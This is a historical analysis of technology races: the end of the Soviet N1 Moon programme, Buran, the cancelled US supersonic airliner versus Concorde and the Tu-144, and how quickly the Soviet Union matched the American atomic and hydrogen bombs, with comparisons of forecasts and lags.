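The Soviet Moon landing programme continued for almost five years after Apollo 11. In May 1974, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*, a government decree removed Mishin and in effect ended the effort. His replacement, Korolev's old opponent Glushko, suspended all work on the N1 about a month after taking over, and later had the remaining rockets and their technical documents destroyed. No scientific council or meeting of chief designers discussed the decision beforehand.

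The Soviet government gave up on its N1 moon rocket after four failures in four launches, although the programme's engineers believed that the fifth would work. Two rockets were ready, and new engines were running for thousands of seconds in tests that required 600. Leonid Smirnov, the official who oversaw the arms and space industries, said in 1991 that even the country's leaders had expected the next launch to succeed. Some engineers suspected that the government stopped because a success would have obliged it to pay for everything that came after. These are hopeful memories of a cancelled project, and the rocket had never reached orbit, so there is good reason to doubt that the fifth launch would have succeeded. But if Smirnov was right about what the leaders expected, the failures alone do not explain why the government stopped when it did.

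Mishin blamed the N1's cancellation on Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of the space industry, and said Ustinov's reason was that "the Americans had beaten us to it". Mishin had lost his job over the N1 and wanted somebody to blame, but Siddiqi offers a similar explanation. Soviet leaders saw little point in a late landing, since it would make people ask why the country had not beaten Apollo. They had also denied being in the race, which made it harder to celebrate coming second. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had never seen much military use for the N1, and he ordered a halt to launches three days before Mishin officially lost his post.

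Money mattered, but less than one might expect. By the mid-1970s the landing programme had cost perhaps 4 to 4.5 billion roubles, very roughly half as much as Apollo. Glushko soon proposed a Moon base of his own, but an expert panel unanimously rejected it because of its cost, difficulty and timetable, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, balked at the price of 100 billion roubles. Yet the decree of February 1976 that formally ended the N1 also approved a shuttle that became the most expensive project in Soviet space history, so the government could find money for a giant rocket when it thought it had a good enough reason.

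The Soviet Union probably lost because it started late, its design bureaus were divided and its rocket was untested. Losing then made the programme easy to abandon, because the chance to be first had justified it, and Glushko's takeover determined when it ended. If Apollo had failed, Soviet leaders probably wouldn't have cancelled a rocket they expected to work soon, since they could still have been first.

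Judging by its spending, the Soviet Union did not concede the space race. It funded space stations and then a shuttle, both with the United States in mind.

### Copying the Space Shuttle

The United States began to develop the reusable Space Shuttle in 1972. Soviet analysts did not believe the official explanation that it would make spaceflight cheaper. Efraim Akim, a scientist at an institute run by Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, recalled in 1993 that their calculations showed NASA's cost figures were unrealistic and ordinary rockets would be a better choice. Then they learned that the Shuttle would also launch from Vandenberg, an air force base in California, and could pass over the main Soviet cities on its first orbit. They calculated that a weapon released from it could reach its target in three and a half minutes, compared with about ten for a missile from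 a submarine near the coast. "We decided to replicate the shuttle without a full understanding of its mission", Akim said.

Several Soviet designers thought they could do better than a copy of the American Shuttle. Glushko proposed a craft without wings, Chelomey proposed a smaller spaceplane, and a third team offered one it had been developing for years. Brezhnev, Smirnov and Keldysh insisted on something identical to the Shuttle. The resulting craft, Buran, flew once, in November 1988, without a crew. The Russian government shelved the project in 1993, after it had cost 14 billion roubles. That is about three times the cost of the Soviet lunar landing programme, though the comparison is rough because the roubles are from different years.

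Soviet planners probably built Buran because they feared the American shuttle was a weapon and wanted to have whatever the other side had. Prestige is a less likely motive, because a copy of a rival's spacecraft, several years late, was unlikely to impress anyone, and the designers had more original ideas available. The same leaders had given up trying to match the Moon landing, which threatened nobody. If their accounts are true, they treated the two losses differently because they saw a danger in only one of them.

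The evidence for the fear is fairly thin. In the best-known story, Brezhnev hears that the Shuttle could swoop over Moscow and orders his officials to find the money. Siddiqi says this sounds like a folk tale and that the truth is probably in archives that may never open. He also says that the Defence Ministry wanted an equivalent to the Shuttle but showed almost no interest in Keldysh's proposal. Akim gave his account from memory seventeen years after the decision. Some of those involved may simply have assumed that the Americans knew what they were doing, and so taken the American choice as evidence of which design was worth having.

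The Soviet Union also moved more slowly than a frightened state might have. It approved its shuttle four years after the Americans had started theirs and flew it seven and a half years after the first American flight in April 1981, so it fell further behind. No American Shuttle ever took off from Vandenberg, and, as with the missile gap, a state had spent heavily to counter a danger that was mostly in its officials' minds.

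### The winner stopped as well

The United States gave up on the Moon before the Soviet Union did. The last Apollo landing was in December 1972, and the Soviet N1 Moon rocket programme continued for another seventeen months. NASA had already cancelled three planned landings in 1970, when the Vietnam War and other programmes were competing for the budget. Kennedy's reasoning also favoured stopping, because he had said that only getting to the Moon first justified the money, and the Americans had done that in 1969. In a race for prestige, the first success can remove both sides' reason to continue, so the fact that the Soviet Union stopped after losing does not show that it stopped because it lost.

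More than fifty years later, the United States is racing to return to the Moon. In October 2026 Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, said the country was in a "new space race" with China, which plans to land astronauts before 2030, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026). NASA flew its first crewed Artemis mission, Artemis II, in April 2026. Artemis III should send four astronauts into Earth orbit for two weeks in the summer of 2027 to practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, though Wall (2026) noted in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that NASA had not announced a firm launch date. Artemis IV is supposed to land on the Moon in 2028, and according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA will not choose between the two landers until tests show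 which is better.

If both countries keep to their plans, the gap between them will be small. Isaacman measured it "in months, not years" in an interview that IANS's *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months* (2026) reported in July. The American landing of 1969 has not deterred China, which, if it succeeds, will reach the Moon about sixty years after the United States did. China had no means of competing in the 1960s and launched its first astronaut only in 2003. The United States has again picked a goal it thinks it can reach first, returning astronauts to the Moon before any Chinese astronaut gets there.

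## Did the United States lose anything by dropping the supersonic airliner?

In June 1963, two years after committing the United States to a Moon landing, Kennedy committed it to building a supersonic airliner. Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already working on theirs. A Soviet plane flew first, in December 1968, and an Anglo-French one followed two months later. Congress cut off funding for the American project in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Rich and capable states rarely concede a race so openly, and the case helps show whether matching a rival's milestone is always worthwhile.

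### How the United States joined

Britain and France entered the race to build a supersonic airliner because they had lost the earlier race to dominate the market for ordinary jets. The British Comet began carrying passengers in 1952, six years before any American jet did, but metal fatigue made several Comets break up in the air, and American manufacturers took over the market. By about 1970, according to their lobby, the Aerospace Industries Association, they had built between 83% and 85% of the world's transport aircraft. The British and French hoped to leapfrog the American jets with a supersonic plane instead of competing with them directly. They would have liked an American partner, but Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), wanted the United States to have its own plane and turned them down. Horwitch (1982) argues in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST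 Program* that this refusal helped drive Britain and France together. In November 1962 they agreed to build Concorde.

Halaby used the agreement to win over Kennedy. He warned that if Concorde succeeded, the United States would lose over 50,000 jobs and its lead in civil aviation, might come to depend on foreigners for supersonic military aircraft, and could even see its president flying in a foreign plane. Kennedy seems to have taken it personally. Halaby recalled him promising to "beat that bastard de Gaulle", the French president.

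Other officials doubted that the plane mattered. The *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published record of the period reports that the department asked ambassadors for their views. George Kennan, then in Yugoslavia, regretted giving the world the impression that the Cold War was a sporting contest, and thought it supremely unimportant whether Americans could fly to Paris in two hours or six. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in a book about scientists in politics, *Advice and Dissent*, reports that the Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme.

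Juan Trippe, the president of Pan American, settled whether the government would back an American supersonic airliner. He wanted a large one, and to get it he let officials know that he might buy Concordes. He announced an order for six on 4 June 1963, and Kennedy announced the American programme the next day. The government took the Concorde orders as a sign that the United States was losing the market, but three years later Trippe told a government committee that they were really "a sort of an insurance program" in case the American plane was late.

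As with the Moon, Kennedy chose a more ambitious target than the other side's. Concorde would carry about 110 people at 1,400 miles an hour. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, gives the American goal as 298 people at 1,800 miles an hour. Aluminium could not stand the heat at that speed, so the plane had to be built from titanium. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with the 2707, whose wings would swing back at high speed. The machinery to move them proved too heavy, and in October 1968 Boeing started again with fixed wings.

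The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, first flew on 31 December 1968. *The Rise & Fall Of The SST* (Goebel, 2025) describes it as a prestige project aided by spies. One agent in France sent Moscow a complete set of Concorde blueprints, though the Tu-144 was far from an exact copy. Horwitch found that no major American official seriously considered the Tu-144 a threat to the aircraft industry.

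### Why Congress stopped paying

Kennedy had told Congress that the project might have to stop or change direction if the technical problems were too hard, if the plane could not cover its costs, or if the public could not tolerate the sonic boom. By 1969 the project was having trouble with all three.

A supersonic plane trails a shock wave that people hear as a bang across a strip of ground tens of miles wide along its whole route. In 1964 the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, averaging 1.3 pounds of pressure per square foot. More than 15,000 people complained, nearly 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, and only 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. Kennedy's proposal had set limits of 1.5 pounds at cruising speed and 2 during acceleration, but Boeing's final design would have produced about 2 at cruising speed and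 3.5 during acceleration.

The sonic boom got worse because Boeing was trying to fix the economics. Without swing wings, a plane of the original size would have cost too much to run, so the FAA accepted a larger one, and the design weight rose from 350,000 pounds to 750,000. An official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." But a louder plane was less likely to get permission to fly over land at full speed, and without those routes Boeing would sell fewer planes.

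Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner when he took office in 1969, and both were unfavourable. Officials on one panel concluded that the foreign threat, the original reason for the programme, was not materialising. A group of outside experts under the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending government support. Nixon continued the programme anyway, and in his *Remarks Announcing Decision To Continue Development of the Supersonic Transport* (1969) he called the plane "essential" if the United States was to keep leading the world in air transport.

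By then the airliner faced organised opposition. William Shurcliff, who worked at a Harvard and MIT physics laboratory, had helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. In 1970 Garwin testified that the plane would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off at once. Russell Train, Nixon's chief environmental adviser, said that 500 supersonic airliners might greatly increase the water vapour in the stratosphere, with unknown effects on the ozone layer and the climate. The House passed the funding that year by four votes, but the Senate rejected it in December. In March 1971 the House voted 215–204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed, 51–46. The House tried to revive the project in May, but the Senate's vote against it was final.

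The airlines were always less keen on the American plane than they looked. They had reserved over 120 places in the queue, but a place usually cost $200,000, which the Treasury would refund if the programme ended, and each plane would cost about $37 million. When the FAA and Boeing asked them to put money at risk, they contributed $58.5 million in all, about 6% of the project's cost. After the vote, supporters tried to carry on without the government but could not interest enough airlines, manufacturers or investors. I think that failure is the best single piece of evidence of what the plane was worth.

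Historians disagree about what decided the vote. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, argues that opponents won mainly because of the sonic boom, whereas *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. The two explanations overlap, since the boom also reduced the number of planes that Boeing could sell. Neither gives Concorde's success as a reason for stopping. Horwitch shows that supporters could always point to Concorde when their other arguments failed, so the rivalry probably kept the American programme going longer.

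### What the winners got

Concorde entered service in January 1976. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, took seven each, and no other airline bought any. The manufacturers built twenty, six of which never carried a paying passenger. Concorde usually had about 100 seats and burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It could fly at full speed only over the sea, and it lacked the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. In July 2000 one crashed outside Paris, killing 113 people, and the last commercial flight was in October 2003. Goebel puts the cost of developing Concorde at about £1.1 billion in 1976 prices, although neither government has ever published full accounts. The operating profit that admirers claim for Concorde leaves out this cost.

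The best-known estimate of Britain's loss comes from David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation. In 1977 he called Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British nuclear reactor design, "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". He estimated that the two projects together had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. People sometimes quote this figure as if it were for Concorde alone.

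Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, used government archives to examine how this happened. He agrees with Henderson that state engineers had too much influence over ministers and that departments kept their doubts to themselves. In 1962 the Treasury already expected costs to rise and sales to disappoint. Ministers carried on because they feared for the British aircraft industry and did not want to annoy France while Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community. In 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology told their minister plainly that Concorde was not an economic project, but he gave the Cabinet a much more optimistic account.

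Kelsey disagrees with Henderson's claim that the British government learned nothing. In the mid-1960s officials expected to build about 150 Concordes. In late 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million for an improved version, and officials advised the government to refuse and to stop after building fourteen for the airlines. So Britain also gave up most of the project, though it did so after winning the race and with much less publicity than the Americans.

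The Soviet Union gained even less from its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144. One broke up at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, began passenger flights in November 1977, and an improved version crashed the following May. The Tu-144 made at most 102 passenger flights.

### What American companies sold instead

In April 1966, eight months before Boeing won the supersonic contract, Pan American ordered 25 of its new 747s. Many people saw the 747 as a stopgap until supersonic planes arrived. It could seat up to 452 people, and American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* says that it had been flying profitably since 1970. Boeing eventually built 1,574 of them, the last in 2022. McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including 60 tankers for the air force, and Lockheed built 250 TriStars. Together that makes 2,270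 wide-body jets, compared with fourteen Concordes in airline service. However, Lockheed lost so much money on the TriStar that it left the airliner business.

The manufacturers had already started these planes when the American government gave up the race. The industry therefore had another product, but the government had not launched it as a substitute.

Britain may have lost a wide-body jet of its own because of the race. In December 1970 the Cabinet cancelled the BAC 3-11, partly because Britain could not afford it alongside Concorde, although ministers accepted that it would have been good for the industry. Europe eventually challenged Boeing through Airbus, which builds subsonic planes. In The Christian Science Monitor's 2003 article *Supersonic swan song*, Horwitch said Concorde had helped by showing that two countries could build an airliner together.

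### Did anyone know at the time?

The decision is easy to approve of now, but it is harder to tell whether officials could have known, before Concorde failed, that falling behind would do the United States so little harm. Most of the forecasts below come from Horwitch and the State Department's record, and the FAA's comes from American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*.

| Who, and when | Prediction | What happened |
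|---|---|---|
| Halaby, 1962 | A successful Concorde would cost the US 50,000 jobs and its lead in civil aviation | Only two airlines bought Concorde |
| Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, advisers to Kennedy, 1963 | A better American plane, two or three years later, would still win most of the market | There was hardly any market |
| A Pentagon economics group, 1965 | With limits on overland flights, Concorde would take about a quarter of some 100 American sales by 1985 | Airlines flew 14 Concordes |
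| Paul Volcker, Treasury official, 1969 | Concorde was no serious threat to American leadership or the balance of payments | He was right |
| FAA, about 1970 | The US would sell 500 planes by 1990, and its trade balance would be $16 billion worse without them | No American airline bought a Concorde |
| Senator Barry Goldwater, 1971 | The US would lose its lead in building airframes within ten years | Boeing still led in 1981 |

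The most alarming forecasts came from people who wanted the plane. In 1971 the Treasury secretary, John Connally, put the eventual loss to the balance of payments at $22 billion, according to a briefing transcript in the Ford Library. Officials with no programme to protect were usually calmer. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and John McCone, the head of the CIA, did not think Concorde was a reason to hurry.

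But most of the calm officials were wrong to assume that a supersonic airliner was worth having, even though they doubted that the United States needed to be first. McNamara thought the American plane would be "far more successful commercially than the Concorde", and Black and Osborne thought the United States had to build one. The officials' advice to wait was still good, because waiting gave the United States time to see whether anyone wanted Concorde.

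The airlines' orders were weak evidence that supersonic planes could make money, because each airline was afraid of being without one if its competitors had one. Charles Tillinghast, the president of TWA, said in 1966 that his company "would love to skip the Concorde", whose running costs he thought were lousy, but that it would have to buy some if the American plane fell much further behind. Trippe also thought Pan American would be in trouble without Concordes on its routes. In 1973 both companies dropped their options, and the fear went away.

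Congress was also lucky, because fuel prices rose sharply in the 1970s and made Concorde's position much worse, which none of these forecasts anticipated. Still, opponents had told Congress before the vote that the Boeing plane would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747. The risk to the stratosphere was much less certain, and some members who voted against the plane because of it may have made the right decision for a weak reason.

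Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST* argues that supersonic airliners don't have to lose money, and blames politics and established business interests for the lack of a successor to Concorde. NASA and American manufacturers tried again in the 1990s, with a design for up to 300 passengers. They gave up in 1999, and Boeing said the price would not cover the cost. In late 2026 there is no supersonic passenger service anywhere, although the American company Boom flew a small demonstrator faster than sound in early 2025.

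### When a milestone is not worth matching

The United States did lose something. The project cost about $1 billion, and Nixon called the vote a severe blow to tens of thousands of workers. But most of the money had been spent by 1971, and finishing the plane would have cost far more. The loss of prestige is harder to measure. Halaby had predicted that the world would presume the United States lacked the technology and the money to compete, but two years after Apollo 11, few people could have believed that. Kelsey thinks the Moon landing made the project easier to scrap, whereas British ministers kept Concorde partly because it was one of the few areas where Britain led.

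The supersonic airliner is close to the case in Koubi's model where R₂ and W are both zero, so the loser suffers nothing from its rival's success and gains nothing by matching it. Concorde gave Britain and France no way to threaten the United States or to stop it from building its own plane later. The military argument for building one was also weak, because the American armed forces already had supersonic aircraft. Congress took little risk, because if Concorde had sold well, Boeing could have resumed work on its design a few years late and competed for the next generation of orders.

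A state can't count on a second chance if the milestone lets its rival attack it, or if the rival's lead widens by itself. The arguments for matching a rival may sound much the same whether or not a state can count on a second chance. Goldwater complained that scientists were using scare techniques against the airliner like those that some of them had used against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But a country whose rival has a faster airliner can buy one or do without, and neither choice would do much to protect it from a rival's hydrogen bomb.

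## How fast did rivals match the atomic and hydrogen bombs?

Soviet leaders thought they needed an atomic bomb, and they could not buy one. The United States tested its first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years and about six weeks later. That was much sooner than American intelligence expected but later than Stalin had planned. How relevant this lag is to later contests depends on what made it possible, since a trailing state today might have spies but not labour camps like Stalin's.

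### From Hiroshima to the first Soviet test

The Soviet project began before the United States had a bomb. Physicists in Leningrad started studying nuclear chain reactions in 1939, and in 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. That autumn a spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, because Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap and the German army was approaching Moscow.

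Stalin restarted Soviet uranium research in 1942 by signing the State Defense Committee's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, which gave the Academy of Sciences until April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The work stayed small. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) puts the staff of the main laboratory at 100 in 1944, including support workers. In May 1945 Beria and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, asked for only another 400 people.

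Soviet spies had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945, but Hiroshima still came as a shock, according to the historian David Holloway, who described the Soviet response in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree of the State Defense Committee (1945) that turned the research into a crash programme. It created a Special Committee of nine under Beria, a directorate to run the laboratories and factories, and a budget outside the ordinary financial controls. The committee was to look for uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and Beria was to obtain fuller intelligence about atomic bombs.

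After meeting Stalin on 25 January 1946, Kurchatov wrote in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* that Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale" and saw no need to look for the cheapest methods. Stalin also thought the state could afford to let several thousand scientists live very well, with country houses and cars. The war had just killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the western part of the country.

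By 1951 the Soviet atomic project employed more than 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany. At least 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, employed about 125,000 at its peak. The 1951 figure is from two years after the first Soviet test, so the workforce that built the first bomb was probably smaller, but it was still very large for such a poor country.

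This is how Koubi would expect a frightened loser to behave, and there is separate evidence that Stalin was frightened, though not of an immediate attack. Holloway thinks Stalin expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years. In 1945 he worried that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the peace settlement. Prestige is an unlikely motive, because the Soviet government said nothing about its test until President Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. It then tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

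### What the forecasters expected

The table compares forecast dates for the first Soviet bomb with the actual date. The Soviet target comes from *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), and the Western estimates come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

| Forecaster | Date expected | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet government, June 1946 | By January 1948 | 20 months too early |
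| CIA, October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| CIA, December 1947 | Probably not before 1953 | More than 3 years too late |
| British intelligence | January 1951 | 16 months too late |
| CIA, July 1948 to September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

The American forecasts became more precise and less accurate. CIA analysts repeated their estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet atomic bomb five days before the Soviet test, and again on 20 September, three days before Truman announced it, according to Burr (2009), a collection of declassified documents. The agency's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was true only when measured from the earliest date his analysts had thought remotely possible.

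The analysts relied too much on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, claimed that they controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium. Analysts used pre-war geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could have, and concluded that it could not have enough for a large programme.

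They had good evidence that this was wrong. A chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported his account. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they believed the Soviets had too little ore for such a project, so they decided that it must be going badly.

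The Soviet atomic programme was late by Stalin's standards but not by American ones. In its July 1948 report, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA said it had learned that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. But the Manhattan Project took a little over two and a half years to get from its first working reactor, in December 1942, to its first test. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, so the same interval would put the first Soviet test in the summer of 1949. The analysts made a similar calculation in 1947 and got January 1950, but treated that date as the worst case.

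### The race against Germany

American scientists had made the opposite mistake about Germany. Physicists who had fled Europe urged the American government to build a bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first. But Germany had decided against an all-out effort by June 1942, before the Manhattan Project had built a reactor. Holloway mentions an estimate that the German project employed about 1,000 people in all. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer thought the physicists were not serious.

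Heisenberg was probably not close to building a bomb when the Americans captured him, although Steury writes that he was on the verge of it. The British secretly recorded Heisenberg and his colleagues after Germany surrendered, and when he heard about Hiroshima he was at first sceptical and then unsure how much uranium a bomb needed. Historians still disagree about whether he had made a mistake, lacked enthusiasm or deliberately held back.

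The Americans had spent most of the Manhattan Project's money by the time they learned how little Germany had done, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. In its most expensive year the project cost about 0.4% of American national income, which Congress would have been much less likely to approve in peacetime. Without the fear of a German bomb, the first atomic test might therefore have come years later. Reports of German work on uranium were also among the reasons that Stalin restarted Soviet research in 1942.

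### What shortened the Soviet lag

Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and this proof seems to have mattered most to the Soviet decision to give the project priority. Soviet leaders had evidence from late 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and by mid-1945 they had a detailed description of one, but they had not made it a priority. According to a KGB officer quoted by Holloway, Beria feared that the enemy was feeding him false reports to draw the country into huge and useless spending. Hiroshima ruled this out, but the effect of the proof is hard to separate from that of the threat, because Stalin learned at the same moment that the bomb worked and that a rival had used it.

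Spies helped most with the design. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He had also reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of fuel into another, would not work. Explosives have to squeeze the plutonium from all sides instead. Soviet physicists could not have discovered the problem themselves because they had no plutonium. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design because Khariton and Kurchatov were under pressure to finish quickly.

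Besides Fuchs, Ted Hall and David Greenglass also spied at Los Alamos. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) reported that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes had identified another spy, Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for seventy years. The Manhattan Project leaked through several spies at once even though it was a military programme with guarded sites.

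Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union range from one year to about three. Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, says that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West. Burr says that spying saved "a year or two". Having the complete design of a bomb did not save more time because the project was waiting for plutonium. The Soviet Union had the description four years before its test, but its production reactor started only in June 1948, and engineers later had to shut it down for about a year because of technical problems.

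The dates for enriched uranium support the estimate of 1951 or 1952. If the Soviet physicists had not known how to make plutonium explode, their easiest alternative would have been a gun-type uranium bomb, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Khariton's team also had to check all the stolen information in case Fuchs was wrong or lying. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, and they thought he had remarkable intuition.

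Uranium was a bigger obstacle for the Soviet Union than for the United States, which had a supply from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where theirs would come from. That spring Khariton and a colleague had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Ore Mountains of East Germany, which supplied much of what the early programme needed. The attempt to corner the world's uranium failed partly because the Soviet Union occupied the right territory and partly because nobody had looked hard for uranium before.

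The Soviet Union also took about 200 specialists from Germany. The most useful was probably Nikolaus Riehl, who set up the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors and became the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour for the 1949 bomb. Other Germans worked on enriching uranium, which cannot have contributed much to a plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had strong physicists of its own, so American officials may have overestimated the Germans' importance.

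Prisoners did much of the heavy work. They mined uranium in Central Asia and put up the building for the plutonium reactor in the Urals, and according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995), very few of the miners were freed even after completing their sentences. Free workers in a peacetime democracy would not have accepted such conditions, and a government that had to answer to voters could hardly have made the bomb its first priority so soon after the war. Spying may have reduced the cost of catching up, as it does in Koubi's model, but it was still enormous.

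### Truman's answer

The United States lost its atomic monopoly on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust from the test in its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that rivals will probably have no comparable way to detect the first deployment of a superintelligence.

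Stalin had wanted secrecy partly to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up, but they sped up anyway. The next step was a hydrogen bomb, which gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. A committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, opposed building one. But as Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, supporters won by arguing that the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb sooner than expected and might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950.

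The Soviet Union was not ahead of the United States on the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had told Moscow about early American ideas for one, and small groups of Soviet physicists had studied the subject since 1946. In the summer of 1949 they recommended developing one, but Beria was busy with the atomic test and did nothing until newspapers reported Truman's decision to pursue the weapon. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Beria's committee discussed the matter within four days, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered a test for 1952. Beria told Stalin that a hydrogen bomb would be difficult and expensive, but that the country needed one because the enemy would have one.

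Truman and Beria each accelerated their country's programme because they believed that the other side was about to build a hydrogen bomb. At that point nobody knew how to build one, and the Soviet programme had barely begun. The American belief was as badly founded as the earlier fear of a German atomic bomb, but this time it became true, because the American decision helped to turn the Soviet research into a full programme.

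### Nine months or three years

The American device of November 1952, called Mike, yielded more than 10 megatons (the equivalent of 10 million tons of TNT), but it weighed about 80 tons. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 yielded about 0.4 megatons. Soviet designers called it the *Sloika*, or layer cake, because it had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Ordinary explosives squeezed the whole assembly but were too weak to produce much fusion. The designers found that a *Sloika* small enough for a bomber could not yield much more than half a megaton to a megaton without a great deal of tritium, a scarce and expensive form of hydrogen.

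Mike had two stages. An atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case produced radiation, which compressed a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other end. Adding fuel can make such a design as powerful as one likes. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. It yielded 1.6 megatons, after the Soviets had cut its power by about half for safety.

The American case against the *Sloika*, explained in an earlier section, rests on how little of its energy came from fusion. Wellerstein and Geist reply that the proportion was the same in Mike, about 20%, because most of Mike's energy came from a final stage of ordinary fission. Energy per kilogram does not settle the matter either, since the *Sloika* produced about 0.08 kilotons per kilogram and Mike about 0.13 (its yield divided by its weight). But Mike's design, unlike the *Sloika*'s, could be improved enormously, and the first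 American bombs that planes could carry produced about ten times as much energy per kilogram as the *Sloika*.

The table gives the Soviet lag for four different comparisons.

| Result compared | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large explosion with substantial fusion | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| A two-stage device | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
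| A two-stage device with solid fuel | March 1954 | November 1955 | 21 months |
| A two-stage bomb dropped from a plane | May 1956 | November 1955 | None, 6 months ahead |

The three-year figure is the best measure of scientific progress, because all modern hydrogen bombs are based on the two-stage design. Both governments had decided to build a hydrogen bomb in early 1950, so the Soviets lagged more because they took longer than because they started late. The Americans took two years and nine months to reach a two-stage explosion, and the Soviets took five years and nine months. But the nine-month figure was more relevant to a general worried about a Soviet attack in 1954, because a 400-kiloton bomb could destroy most of a city.

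Spies helped the Soviets much less with the hydrogen bomb, and some of what they supplied was misleading. Fuchs had described the American ideas of 1946, which centred on a design that could not work. A Soviet group kept trying to develop it, under the name *Truba* (tube), until the end of 1953. Fuchs had also passed on the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel, the key to the two-stage bomb, but Soviet physicists treated it as a backup and did not analyse it. The Americans did not see its full importance until 1951 either. Goncharov, who worked in the Soviet weapons laboratory, may have wanted to play down the spies' role, but Wellerstein and Geist also conclude that spies helped little. They add that the Russian security services would probably have claimed the credit by now if they could, since it would have discredited Andrei Sakharov, the bomb designer who became a dissident.

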